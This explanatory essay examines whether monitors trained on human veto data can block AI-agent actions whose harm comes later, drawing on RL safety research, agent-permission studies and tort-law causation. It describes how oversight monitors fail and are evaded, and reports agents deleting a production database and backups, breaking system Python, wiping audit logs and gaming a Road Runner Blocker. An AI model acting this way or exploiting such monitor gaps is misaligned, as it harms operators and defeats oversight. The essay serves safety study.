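# Can oversight trained on human judgments catch harms that arrive many steps later?

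## Human vetoes and the case against relying on them

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. People who use agents often keep a veto, which lets a human overseer stop a proposed action before the agent carries it out. But an agent proposes actions much faster than anyone can read them, so developers have looked for ways to automate the overseer. One way is to train a model, called an imitation monitor, to block what the human would have blocked. The model learns from veto data, a record of situations and proposed actions in which a human has labeled each action blocked or allowed.

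It is an open question whether such a monitor would stop an action whose harm comes much later. Some actions do no visible damage at the time but lead to disaster weeks later, after other events or other people's actions. An overseer who looks only at the action may well allow it, and a faithful copy of that overseer would do the same wherever it runs. The argument for this has four premises on different subjects (machine learning, human judgment and how disasters happen), so evidence for one does little to support the others.

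### Making veto data

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, so it normally has to do something terrible at least once before it learns not to. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gave an early and clear method meant to prevent even the first such action.

In their scheme, a human sits between the agent and its environment. At each time step, the human sees the current state *s* and the agent's proposed action *a*, and lets the action through unless it is catastrophic. If it is, the human sends a safe action *a\** to the environment instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. The system stores each pair (*s*, *a*) with a binary label for whether the human blocked the action. The researchers then train a classifier, called the Blocker, on these labeled pairs. Once the Blocker predicts the human's labels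 well on examples kept out of its training, it permanently replaces the human. It scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold, which the researchers set to let through as few catastrophes as possible, even though this means blocking some acceptable actions. They can also use the same Blocker on a different agent without collecting new labels.

They tried this on three Atari games, with mixed results, and two of them played the overseer for about four and a half hours per game. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds on average to process an observation, and roughly one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, which left 120 labelled catastrophes to learn from. In 0.8 seconds a person can see that a paddle is about to enter a forbidden zone, but can't trace an action through a hundred further moves, which the experiments did not require.

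More recent veto data comes from ordinary computer work. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people do 20 web tasks each alongside an agent, and marked every step at which the person stepped in. They then trained language models to estimate, step by step,

p(y_t = 1 | o_t, â_t, τ_{t−1}),

where y_t is 1 if the human intervenes at step t, o_t is what the screen shows, â_t is the action that the agent proposes, and τ_{t−1} is the history up to that point. Everything to the right of the bar is past or present. If the future enters at all, it enters through the head of the person who supplied the label. And the people in this study mostly stepped in over things they could see: the agent had clicked the wrong element, or was going round in circles, or had ignored a price limit. Some did stop the agent early for fear of a mistake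 they could not undo, particularly in tasks that earlier errors had forced them to repeat.

Imitating everyday decisions of this sort is feasible. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various imagined situations. A model that used a person's earlier answers, and those of similar people, predicted the remaining answers with 85.1% accuracy.

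The argument needs changes before it applies to automated overseers that are not imitation monitors. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators sorted 4,939 actions on real websites into safe, low-risk and high-risk. They judged consequences, which is not quite the same as saying what they would block, and they could revise a label after seeing what the action did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions in place of a human approver but works from written rules, more than twenty by default. One group of rules covers actions that make a system harder to monitor, such as disabling logging. Whoever wrote that rule had already thought about a late harm, so the classifier does not depend on a busy user thinking of it.

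Vetoes also have a more mundane problem, which is that people stop paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. The company hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them careless. But Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar but milder problem. In a simulated day, 34 people approved or denied each of an assistant's 18 actions. They blocked about 60% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked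 for, and 12 of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

So an "allowed" label can mean that someone considered the action and found it harmless, or only that someone clicked. This is a serious defect in raw veto data, but it is separate from the problem of late harms, because the command the testers missed was obviously dangerous. The argument about late harms is more interesting if we assume that the labellers are rested, attentive and competent, since if it holds for them, it also holds for tired ones.

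### What counts as a catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer "deems unacceptable under any circumstances", even while the system is still learning the task. For example, a self-driving car can be allowed to drive too slowly while it learns, but not to hit a pedestrian.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field of getting AI systems to do what people intend, also define a catastrophe as an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. Applying this definition means judging a whole course of events rather than a single proposed action.

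The two definitions usually agree, but they can give opposite answers about late harms. Suppose an attentive overseer examines an action, finds nothing wrong and allows it, and a disaster follows a month later. If an action is catastrophic only when the overseer deems it so, this one was not, and a Blocker that copied the overseer perfectly would have a perfect record. ("Deems" could mean what the overseer would think after learning everything, but the stored labels record what the overseer thought at the time.) If a catastrophe is an outcome, the disaster counts and the perfect copy failed. The worry about late harms only makes sense under this second definition.

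### Three actions and three kinds of distance

The simplest kind of case is an agent deleting a live database, as happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, reports that a coding agent misread a routine task and wiped the company's data and backups, and that a 30-hour outage followed. According to the founder, whose account is given in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the cloud provider deleted both, so the harm was complete as soon as the command finished.

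For harms that take longer, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, describe a case they observed. An agent has to get a project running, finds that the machine has the wrong version of the programming language Python, and upgrades the copy that the operating system relies on. The project now works, but the package manager and some critical services needed the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. If those services kept running until the machine's next scheduled restart and then failed to come back, the harm would arrive late, even though nobody other than the agent had done anything to cause it.

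Chen and colleagues also mention an agent that cleans up old logs, which prevents later audits from tracing what happened. Suppose the agent deletes the logs to free disk space, and weeks later someone breaks into the system. Without a record of who did what, investigators cannot work out how the intruder got in or what else the intruder touched. The agent does not cause the break-in, but it does cause the failure to trace it, and even that failure would do no harm if another person had not decided to commit a crime.

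How serious any of this is depends on whose machine is affected. Losing a log on a hobbyist's laptop is a nuisance, but losing one at a hospital or power company could allow an attack to go on for months instead of being contained.

At least three distances separate an act from its harm: the time that passes, the number of further steps, and the number of choices other people make along the way. A single scale from "near" to "far" would therefore hide differences between these cases. The database deletion is near its harm on all three. The provider's decision to let one call erase the backups contributed, but it came before the agent's act, so it isn't a choice between the act and the harm. The upgrade is some way from its harm in time and one or two steps away, with no one else's choice in between. The log deletion is far from its harm on all three, and the choice in between is wrongful.

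The distances can also vary separately. An agent could schedule a command that erases the database in six months, which involves a long delay but hardly any steps and no other people. It could set off a chain of forty automatic scripts that does its damage within two seconds. Or it could post a password on a public page, where a thief picks it up a minute later, so the harm comes quickly but still depends on someone else's decision. A labeller might find some of these much easier to spot than others. Anyone who reads the scheduled command can see that it will erase the database, so delay itself may not be the main difficulty.

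### The argument

The case against relying on an imitation monitor then goes as follows.

1. An imitation monitor blocks the actions that its labellers would have blocked, and lets the others through.
2. Labellers block an action only when they connect it to a harm.
3. People make that connection less readily when the harm is hard to foresee or passes through someone else's act.
4. Some catastrophes arrive only by such routes.

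Therefore an imitation monitor would tend to let through the actions that lead to those catastrophes.

The first premise, that training on vetoes yields a copy of the labeller, blind spots included, could be false in two ways. The model might be worse than the labeller, because it can fail to recognise a dangerous action that looks unlike its training examples. The conclusion would then still hold, and the problem would be worse. The model might instead be better than the labeller, which would help. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about computer systems before it is trained on vetoes, so it might learn something like "block what leads to harm" from the labels and apply that more thoroughly than the labellers did.

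The claim that labellers block an action only when they connect it to a harm is about how people behave, and people seem to block actions for other reasons too. If so, labellers will veto some dangerous actions by accident. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people decide permissions using rules of thumb about an action's scope, its apparent risk, how familiar it is and whether it fits the task, rather than fully assessing what the agent is about to do. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

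Changing the system's own copy of Python often requires administrator rights, and cleaning up logs involves deleting data. Many of these people might refuse both requests for those reasons, without considering the next restart or a possible intruder. This is a gap in the argument, though there is reason to doubt that it is large.

These rules of thumb catch a late harm when the action happens to resemble something people already distrust. The same survey found that 81.3% of respondents were more likely to grant a request with a clearly bounded scope, and "remove log files older than 90 days from this folder" is a very clearly bounded request.

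The third premise, that foresight fails more often for some routes than for others, is also about people, and it combines two kinds of failure. A labeller may not think of the harm. Hardly anyone who approves a Python upgrade thinks of the services that depend on the old version. Or a labeller may think of the harm and discount it, reasoning that an intruder might come one day, but that any harm would be the intruder's doing and tidying a disk is not a crime. Better information would help with the first failure but might not help with the second. Courts face a related question when they decide whether an act was the proximate cause of a harm, meaning that the link is close enough to hold the actor responsible. The argument depends on people discounting such harms when they decide what to forbid, and they may not use the same standard for that as when they decide whom to blame.

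The last premise is about the world, and the word "only" matters here too. If a dangerous chain of events includes a later action by the agent that any labeller would stop, missing the early one does little harm, because the monitor can still veto the later one. In the log case, the agent takes no such later action. The intruder acts next, without submitting proposals to any monitor, and by the time the investigators want the logs, it is too late for a veto to help.

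Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion describes only a tendency ("less readily", not "never"), and some labellers would object to deleting audit logs for exactly the right reason. A monitor that caught nine in ten such actions would be good enough for most purposes. But it would be a weak safeguard against outcomes that must not happen even once, because an agent working all day on thousands of machines will fairly soon propose an action that the monitor misses. Most misses will do no harm, because most deleted logs are never needed, and for the same reason these misses will usually leave no trace in the veto data used to train the next monitor.

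## Harms that can be stopped at the last moment and harms that cannot

The argument's fourth premise depends on the difference between catastrophes that a monitor can still stop at the last moment and those it can't.

Saunders and colleagues faced this distinction when they decided what to count as a catastrophe in their Atari games. In Pong, they counted the agent's paddle going too close to the bottom of the screen. The agent can avoid that by moving up just before the paddle enters the forbidden zone, whatever it did earlier. But it often can't avoid losing a point at the last moment, because the paddle is too far away to reach the ball, and the mistake that left it there may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

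They call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if adjusting course just before it happens is enough to avert it. To prevent one, an overseer only has to notice that it is about to happen and know one action that stops it, so the overseers didn't need to be good at Pong. If they had instead been asked to veto moves that lose a point, they would have had to predict the rest of the rally.

### The point of no return

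A little notation makes the distinction exact. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching the catastrophe from state s, over every policy (every rule for choosing actions) that the agent could follow from then on. At the catastrophe itself, V = 1. Let Q(s, a) be the average of V over the states that action a might lead to:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum is over the possible next states s′, and V(s) is the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

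The point of no return is the action that takes V to 1, since no later choice makes any difference. An ideal veto blocks any action for which Q(s, a) exceeds a small tolerance.

Suppose an agent is at a fork and can take a risky action or a careful one. The risky action leads to state 1, where every available action leads to state 2, and so on through states 3 and 4 to a catastrophe. Nothing looks wrong until the catastrophe, five steps after the fork. The careful action leads to permanent safety 99 times in 100 and to state 1 the other time.

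We find the values by working backwards. Every action in state 4 leads to the catastrophe, so each action has Q = 1 and the state has V = 1. The same then holds for states 3, 2 and 1. At the fork, the risky action has Q = 1. The careful action has Q = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, which is also V at the fork.

| Where the agent is and what it does | Chance of catastrophe at the very next step | Q | V | Q − V |
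|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, risky action | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Fork, careful action | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| State 1, 2 or 3, any action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State 4, any action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A monitor that vetoes only when harm looks imminent uses the first column of numbers. It allows the risky action and the next three, then raises an alarm in state 4, where every alternative also leads to catastrophe. If it looks four steps ahead, it still detects the catastrophe only in state 1, one step too late. An ideal veto with a tolerance of 0.05 blocks the risky action at the fork and allows the careful one.

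Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use the same quantity to study hospital care, and they prove that it splits into three parts:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a) + P(s, a) + M(s, a).

F is the chance that the action causes the bad outcome immediately. P is the chance that it leads to a dead end, a state from which the bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does. M is the chance that bad luck causes the bad outcome later, despite the best possible choices. A last-moment monitor estimates F, but for the risky action at the fork, F is zero and all of the danger is in P.

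One limitation of V for AI agents is that it treats other people as part of the environment. For example, if an agent deletes audit logs and there is a 2% chance that an intruder will ever make them necessary, Q is about 0.02. The deletion is not a point of no return in the strict sense, but it raises the risk, which may or may not then exceed the tolerance.

The other is that V is defined on the assumption that somebody will take the best action from here on, and a veto can't make anyone do that. If an agent schedules a command to erase a database in six months, V stays near zero until then, because anyone who knew about the command could cancel it. But a monitor that can only block proposals may never get another proposal related to the command, so its last chance to prevent the erasure was when the agent proposed scheduling it. The Pong monitor could do more than block, since it replaced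 each blocked move with "up".

### Comparing an action with the alternatives

A fixed limit on Q works badly when every option is dangerous. With a tolerance of 0.005 in the example, the veto would forbid even the careful action, and in states 1 to 4 it would forbid every action with no benefit.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) block an action only if it is riskier than handing control to a backup policy, such as one that brakes a robot to a halt. Their monitor estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then switching to the backup, subtracts the risk of switching right away, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold η. If the backup is the best possible policy, that difference is Q − V, shown in the last column of the table. It is 0.99 for the risky action at the fork and 0 everywhere else, so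 the monitor vetoes only that action, at the only point where a veto is useful.

The rule switches off once the backup policy can't help. Wagener and colleagues want this because it leaves a learning robot free to explore. It is less attractive on a company's servers, where operators would still want an alarm so they could at least limit the damage. And if the estimate of V is wrongly high, the monitor switches off while the backup policy could still help.

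A gap rule also has trouble with harm that builds up gradually. Suppose fifty successive actions each raise V by 0.02, from 0 to 1. A gap rule with η = 0.05 allows all fifty, while a limit of 0.05 on Q blocks the third. The guarantee that Wagener and colleagues prove allows for this buildup. In the simplest case, the agent's risk is at most the estimated risk of the backup policy plus η/(1 − γ), where γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much weight later steps get. If γ is 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.1 overall. In cases like this, there is no single fatal action for a labeller to find.

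In one experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. One version of the monitor predicted the height after only the proposed action, while others planned several steps ahead. The one-step version prevented every violation during training, but the robot was consistently unsafe when the researchers removed the monitor. Robots trained with the multi-step versions stayed safe without them. The researchers suspect that the one-step version sometimes blocked every available action, which would have left the robot no way to learn to avoid interventions.

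### Evidence from hospitals, driving and software

The chain of states is invented, but some evidence suggests that real harms have early points of no return. Fatemi and colleagues trained neural networks on the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died, to estimate when death had become unavoidable. Among patients kept out of training who died, 2.7% appeared to have reached this point up to 48 hours before the recorded death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. About 5% were under the networks' most serious warning for all of their last 24 hours, and 13.9% for all of their last eight.

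These cases are a minority, and nobody can rerun a patient's illness with different treatment to check that death was unavoidable. The recorded death can also mark the point when doctors withdrew care, and that decision may have made some of these outcomes look inevitable. Still, the doctors in these cases kept choosing treatments for hours or days, and if the model is right, none of those choices could have saved the patient.

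*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test in simulated driving, where a language model steers a car between obstacles using a written description of the scene. The researchers trained one monitor on whether each action led to a crash at the very next step. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it did all the driving. When the same policy took over only at the monitor's alarm, it hardly improved the language model's success rate, because the alarm often came when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

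Pandya and colleagues' own monitor learns from the outcomes of whole journeys. It applies reachability analysis, a method from control engineering for finding the states from which failure can still be avoided. The monitor uses distance from failure, whereas V uses probability. It raised the success rate more than the other monitors for all three driving models they tested. But it also overestimated safety, and caught only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed. Training it required a simulator in which the car could crash as often as necessary, and most office work has no comparable simulator.

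They also tested an online shopping task, which shows that points of no return don't depend on speed or momentum. An agent had to bring a shopping cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Removing a cheap item looks like progress, but it uses up one of the five removals, and after too many of these the agent can no longer get the total low enough. One small language model failed this way, and an overseer who judged each removal on its own could easily have approved every one. The model succeeded from five of eight starting carts, while the trained monitor and GPT-4o, a larger model with no special training, each succeeded from seven. Eight carts is a very small test.

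An early warning is useful only if it comes before the harm becomes unavoidable, but researchers often measure its lead time from the harm itself. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested a forecasting monitor on simulated cars, and the monitor gave a warning before every violation. In one collision scenario, the warning came 23.87 seconds ahead at the strictest setting but only 0.34 seconds ahead at the loosest, which is probably too late to brake.

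The most rigorous work on software agents so far avoids the problem by assumption, though for a good reason. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) reduce an agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. They use logs to estimate how each type of command alters these facts, then work backwards from the harmful states, much as in the table above. V is calculated for the best future choices, but they assume that the agent will always pick the most dangerous command still allowed. Their filter forbids commands until even this worst case is acceptably safe.

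In Baheri and Wei's test, harm required a sequence of commands, such as deleting files and then sending something out. The 4,000 logged runs contained no such sequence. A simpler filter treated anything absent from the logs as impossible, so it certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent then did harm every time. Their filter instead treats a command as maximally uncertain if the logs don't show it being used in the current state. It allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs with seven agents. Without the filter, the worst of those agents did harm in 84.7% of its runs.

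The method assumes that an agent can always stop safely and hand over to a human, unless the harm has already happened. If so, V is 0 until the harm happens, and every harm is locally avoidable. This assumption is often reasonable for software, but not for a moving car. When an irreversible command does its damage later, the engineer can list the command itself as the harm. But someone must first work out which command makes the damage inevitable, and a labeller who misses late harms fails to recognise that command.

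It is less clear how often agents pass such points in ordinary work. Most of the evidence concerns failed tasks rather than catastrophes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the run succeed, and distinguishes it from the step where the failure becomes visible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that decisive errors cluster in the early steps of two hand-designed agent systems, but are spread throughout the runs of a system that assembles its own team of agents.

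An early error can still be recoverable, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs and also finds that faults mostly enter early, but in most of these runs the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if any of the agents had used it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested recoverability directly by restarting coding agents from intermediate points in failed runs and measuring how often the agents then succeeded. This let them locate a point of no return for a given failure. Restarting from the points identified by these measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Each point of no return is specific to the agent tested, and a more capable agent might have recovered from a later point.

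The fourth premise is true of some harms, which become unavoidable well before they appear, but not of every disaster. When an agent is about to wipe a live database with a single command, a veto at the last moment is early enough. An early point of no return also isn't necessarily hard to foresee, since anyone who plans the five removals in the shopping task in advance will see the trap.

### What the Atari experiments tested

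Imitation monitors had their first real success in the 2017 experiments, but Saunders and colleagues had deliberately chosen catastrophes that were all locally avoidable. They counted it as a catastrophe if the agent entered the forbidden zone in Pong, shot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or died on the first level of Road Runner.

The researchers slowed the game down for the 4.5 hours of human oversight, then ran the Blocker at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours. Without any oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also kept out an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, agents still died, but the rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

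An earlier version of the Road Runner monitor did much worse. It kept deaths low at first, but after 16 million frames they climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to die at the right moment so that it could repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling with the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but by trial and error the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because that corner looks different from the rest of the screen.

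The researchers then found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used for training. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They could find the right label by looking at a frame again, because it showed whether the coyote was about to touch the bird. But if a harm arrives many steps later, a second look at the same frame might show nothing wrong.

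Saunders and colleagues expect their method to work better for locally avoidable catastrophes, which can be stopped at the last moment, and note that driving involves both these and catastrophes that cannot. The perfect record in Pong shows that a model can learn to copy a person who recognises danger one step away, but it is no evidence about dangers the person would have had to recognise hundreds of frames earlier.

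### The cost of enough labels

Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the human time that a monitor requires:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person takes to process one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the model needs to learn from. For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Training the monitor took little human time only because the agent was incompetent. A beginner constantly moves towards the forbidden zone, so the overseer soon collects 120 examples. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to stay away and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent like that, teaching the monitor one simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Today's agents are much more like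 the trained agent than the beginner.

A version of this problem arose in Space Invaders. After a few vetoes, the agent stayed to the left of the left-hand barrier and seldom went near the other two. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect examples of it shooting those two, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge, they estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders adds that if some situations arise only late in training, a human has to watch the whole time unless something detects each new situation and calls the human back.

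Labelling takes longer when harms arrive late, because a labeller has to find out what depends on an action to judge its distant effects. That takes minutes rather than 0.8 seconds. At five minutes per action, with ρ still at 100,000 and N at 120, the total is about 114 years. A language model already trained on a lot of text about computers may need far fewer than 120 examples, but even five would take nearly five years of labelling. Starting the agent close to the danger, as in Space Invaders, would lower ρ, but researchers can do this only if they already know where the danger is.

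Waiting for things to go wrong and then looking for the action responsible is also slow and unreliable. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts needed three rounds of annotation, including discussions of the cases they were unsure about, to identify the decisive step in failed agent runs. Automating the search hasn't solved the problem. Shen and colleagues found the decisive step in failed coding runs by restarting them, then asked four leading language models to find the mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named that step.

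The formula also assumes that the overseer recognises every catastrophic action, which was nearly true in Pong. If labellers recognise only a fraction r of them, the labelling time becomes C = t × ρ × N / r. If they recognise one in ten, the work takes ten times as long. By the time they have blocked 120 fatal actions, they have let through 1,080 others, each of which goes into the training data marked "allowed".

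## Proximate cause and foreseeability in law

The number of fatal actions that labellers recognise depends on how well people connect an action with later harm. According to the argument against imitation monitors, people do this less readily when the harm is hard to foresee or comes about through someone else's act. Judges and juries have long faced a related question when they decide whether a careless person must pay for harm that their act caused in an unusual way. Most of these cases fall under negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness.

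Court rulings are indirect evidence about oversight, because courts rule after the harm has happened and an overseer has to decide beforehand. But few institutions have argued for so long, or in such detail, about how far responsibility for an act extends.

### Factual cause

Judges usually split the question of causation in two. They first ask whether the act was a factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the act. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, describes a man who poisoned his mother's milk. She drank it but died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work. She would have died anyway, so the son did not cause her death.

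This but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, neither shot passes the test. Courts still treat both as causes, as Knobe and Shapiro note in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021).

A bigger problem is that the but-for test has no stopping point. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter of an online casebook, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a Porsche in a supermarket car park. The Porsche's owner is a trauma surgeon. While she waits for a taxi, a less experienced intern treats her patient, and the patient dies. If the surgeon would have saved him, the collision is a but-for cause of his death and of his wife's loss. The test also has no limit going back in time. Simester's example is a killing that would not have happened if the killer's grandmother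 had not given birth to the killer's father.

Judges also ask whether a factual cause was a proximate cause, meaning one linked closely enough to the harm to make the actor responsible. In a 2014 passage reprinted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the US Supreme Court said this test rules out liability when the link is so weak that the result is "mere fortuity". The word "proximate" is misleading because courts often hold people liable for acts that were not the nearest to the harm in space or time.

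Simester also gives a reason unrelated to fairness for setting a limit: the influence of an act can fade. Suppose someone drops a ping-pong ball on one side of a turbulent stream that divides into two channels further down. The ball's position at each moment affects its position at the next, but by the time it reaches the fork, the side where it was dropped may make no difference to which channel it enters. In the notation used earlier for the risk of catastrophe, both choices then have the same Q, so an overseer who ignores the distant effect makes no mistake.

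This is a good reason to disregard most remote consequences of most actions, but it doesn't apply to effects that don't fade with time. For example, a deleted log is still missing six months later.

### Four tests of proximate cause

In *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), the English Court of Appeal considered a fire that destroyed a ship. Stevedores were moving cases of petroleum fuel when their sling knocked a plank into the hold, causing a spark that lit petrol vapour. Arbitrators found that some damage to the ship was reasonably foreseeable but the spark was not. Bankes, one of the judges, considered the spark's unforeseeability irrelevant because dropping the plank was careless and the fire was its direct result. The charterers, who answered for the stevedores, therefore owed the full loss of almost £200,000. Another judge, Scrutton, explained that damage is not "direct" if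 it comes from independent causes unconnected with the careless act. On this test, foreseeability helps to decide whether an act was careless, but not how far liability for it extends.

Forty years later, the Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from Australia, rejected the direct-consequences test in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (Simonds, 1961). Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound*, after the ship involved. Early on 30 October 1951, the ship's charterers carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where welders were refitting another vessel. On the afternoon of 1 November, molten metal fell from the wharf onto cotton waste floating on debris. The waste set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

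The trial judge had found, after hearing extensive expert evidence, that the charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. This finding decided the case because Simonds, giving the court's judgment, held that a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The oil had also done minor, foreseeable damage by clogging the dock company's slipways, but that did not make the charterers liable for the fire, which was a different kind of damage.

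Baron Pollock, an English judge, had already written in 1850 that nobody should be liable for consequences that no reasonable man would expect (quoted in Owen, 2009). Simonds notes that this was Pollock's personal opinion, not the court's.

One of the Australian judges had remarked that the ordinary man in the street would name the oil spill as the cause of the fire without hesitating. Simonds agreed that the man probably would, but thought he would probably add that he had never believed such a fire possible. People can easily trace a harm back to an act even when they would never have predicted that the act would cause it, so their judgments about causes are a poor measure of foresight.

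The dock company's works manager was in much the same position as someone overseeing an AI agent. When he saw the oil, he ordered the welders to stop and asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to continue. The answer, and his own belief that furnace oil would not burn in the open, persuaded him that it was. He let the work restart, with instructions to keep anything flammable from falling into the oil. He was attentive and had considered the danger of fire, but a monitor trained on his decisions would still have learned to allow welding above furnace oil.

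The court's finding about what people could have known is less reliable than it looks. In 1966, the Privy Council reached the opposite result about the same fire, in a suit brought by the owners of ships at the wharf. This time, the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in rare conditions. The court held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk of serious damage when it would cost nothing to avoid. In the first case, the dock company had little reason to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because its own welders had started it.

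Another test concerns who is hurt rather than how. Cardozo (1928), in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, wrote for a four-to-three majority of New York's highest court. Two railway guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged his package, which held fireworks wrapped in newspaper. It exploded on the rails, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo reasoned that the guards might have wronged the package's owner but not Palsgraf, who was standing far away, because nothing about the package suggested danger to her. He held that a person owes care only to those whom a reasonable person would see as at risk, and he considered this a question of duty that comes before any question of causation.

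Under Cardozo's standard, a careless person can be liable if some kind of accident was plainly possible, even if the way it happened was unexpected. This standard is easier for an overseer to apply than one that requires tracing forty steps.

Andrews, who dissented, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that judges then have to decide how far to follow the consequences. He listed considerations instead of giving a rule: whether the act was a substantial factor, whether the sequence was natural and continuous, how many other causes came in between, whether prudent foresight would have predicted the result, and how remote it was in time and space. He would have let Palsgraf win, arguing that, given an explosion, an injury to someone 25 or 30 feet away was very likely. Much of his disagreement with Cardozo about foresight comes from their different starting points, since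 Cardozo had asked what a guard could foresee on looking at a parcel wrapped in newspaper.

The most recent of the four tests comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute writes for courts. Section 29 limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", where "tortious" means legally wrongful. Hecht (2009), in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, repeats the drafters' illustration. A hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so he is not liable for it.

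In that Iowa case, a couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces untied in their yard, about 38 feet from a road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road, and a pastor who swerved to avoid it crashed. The lower court had dismissed the claim because it considered the risk unforeseeable. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 29 and sent the case to trial, because a jury could decide that this was the sort of harm that made it careless to leave the pieces untied.

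The new risk standard may not change much in practice. Its drafters acknowledge that it resembles a foreseeability test in negligence cases, but prefer it because they consider it clearer. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts “Risk Standard” For Determining Proximate Cause* points out that the pastor would still have to show that his injury was a reasonably foreseeable result.

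In every test that relies on foresight, the answer depends on how someone describes the harm. In the plank case, "damage to the ship" was foreseeable and "a spark that ignites vapour" was not. *Foreseeability Conventions* argues that this problem would be intractable if lawyers, judges and juries had not settled on conventions about how general the description should be. The people who label an agent's actions have no such conventions. One may ask whether deleting a log could lose information somebody needs, while another asks whether it could help a burglar escape in March, and they may well give different answers about the same command.

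### Two senses of foreseeability

Zipursky (2009) examines how negligence law uses foreseeability to decide whether someone was careless, whether they owed a duty, and whether their act was a proximate cause. The Restatement's drafters complain that a foreseeability test leaves it unclear "what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time".

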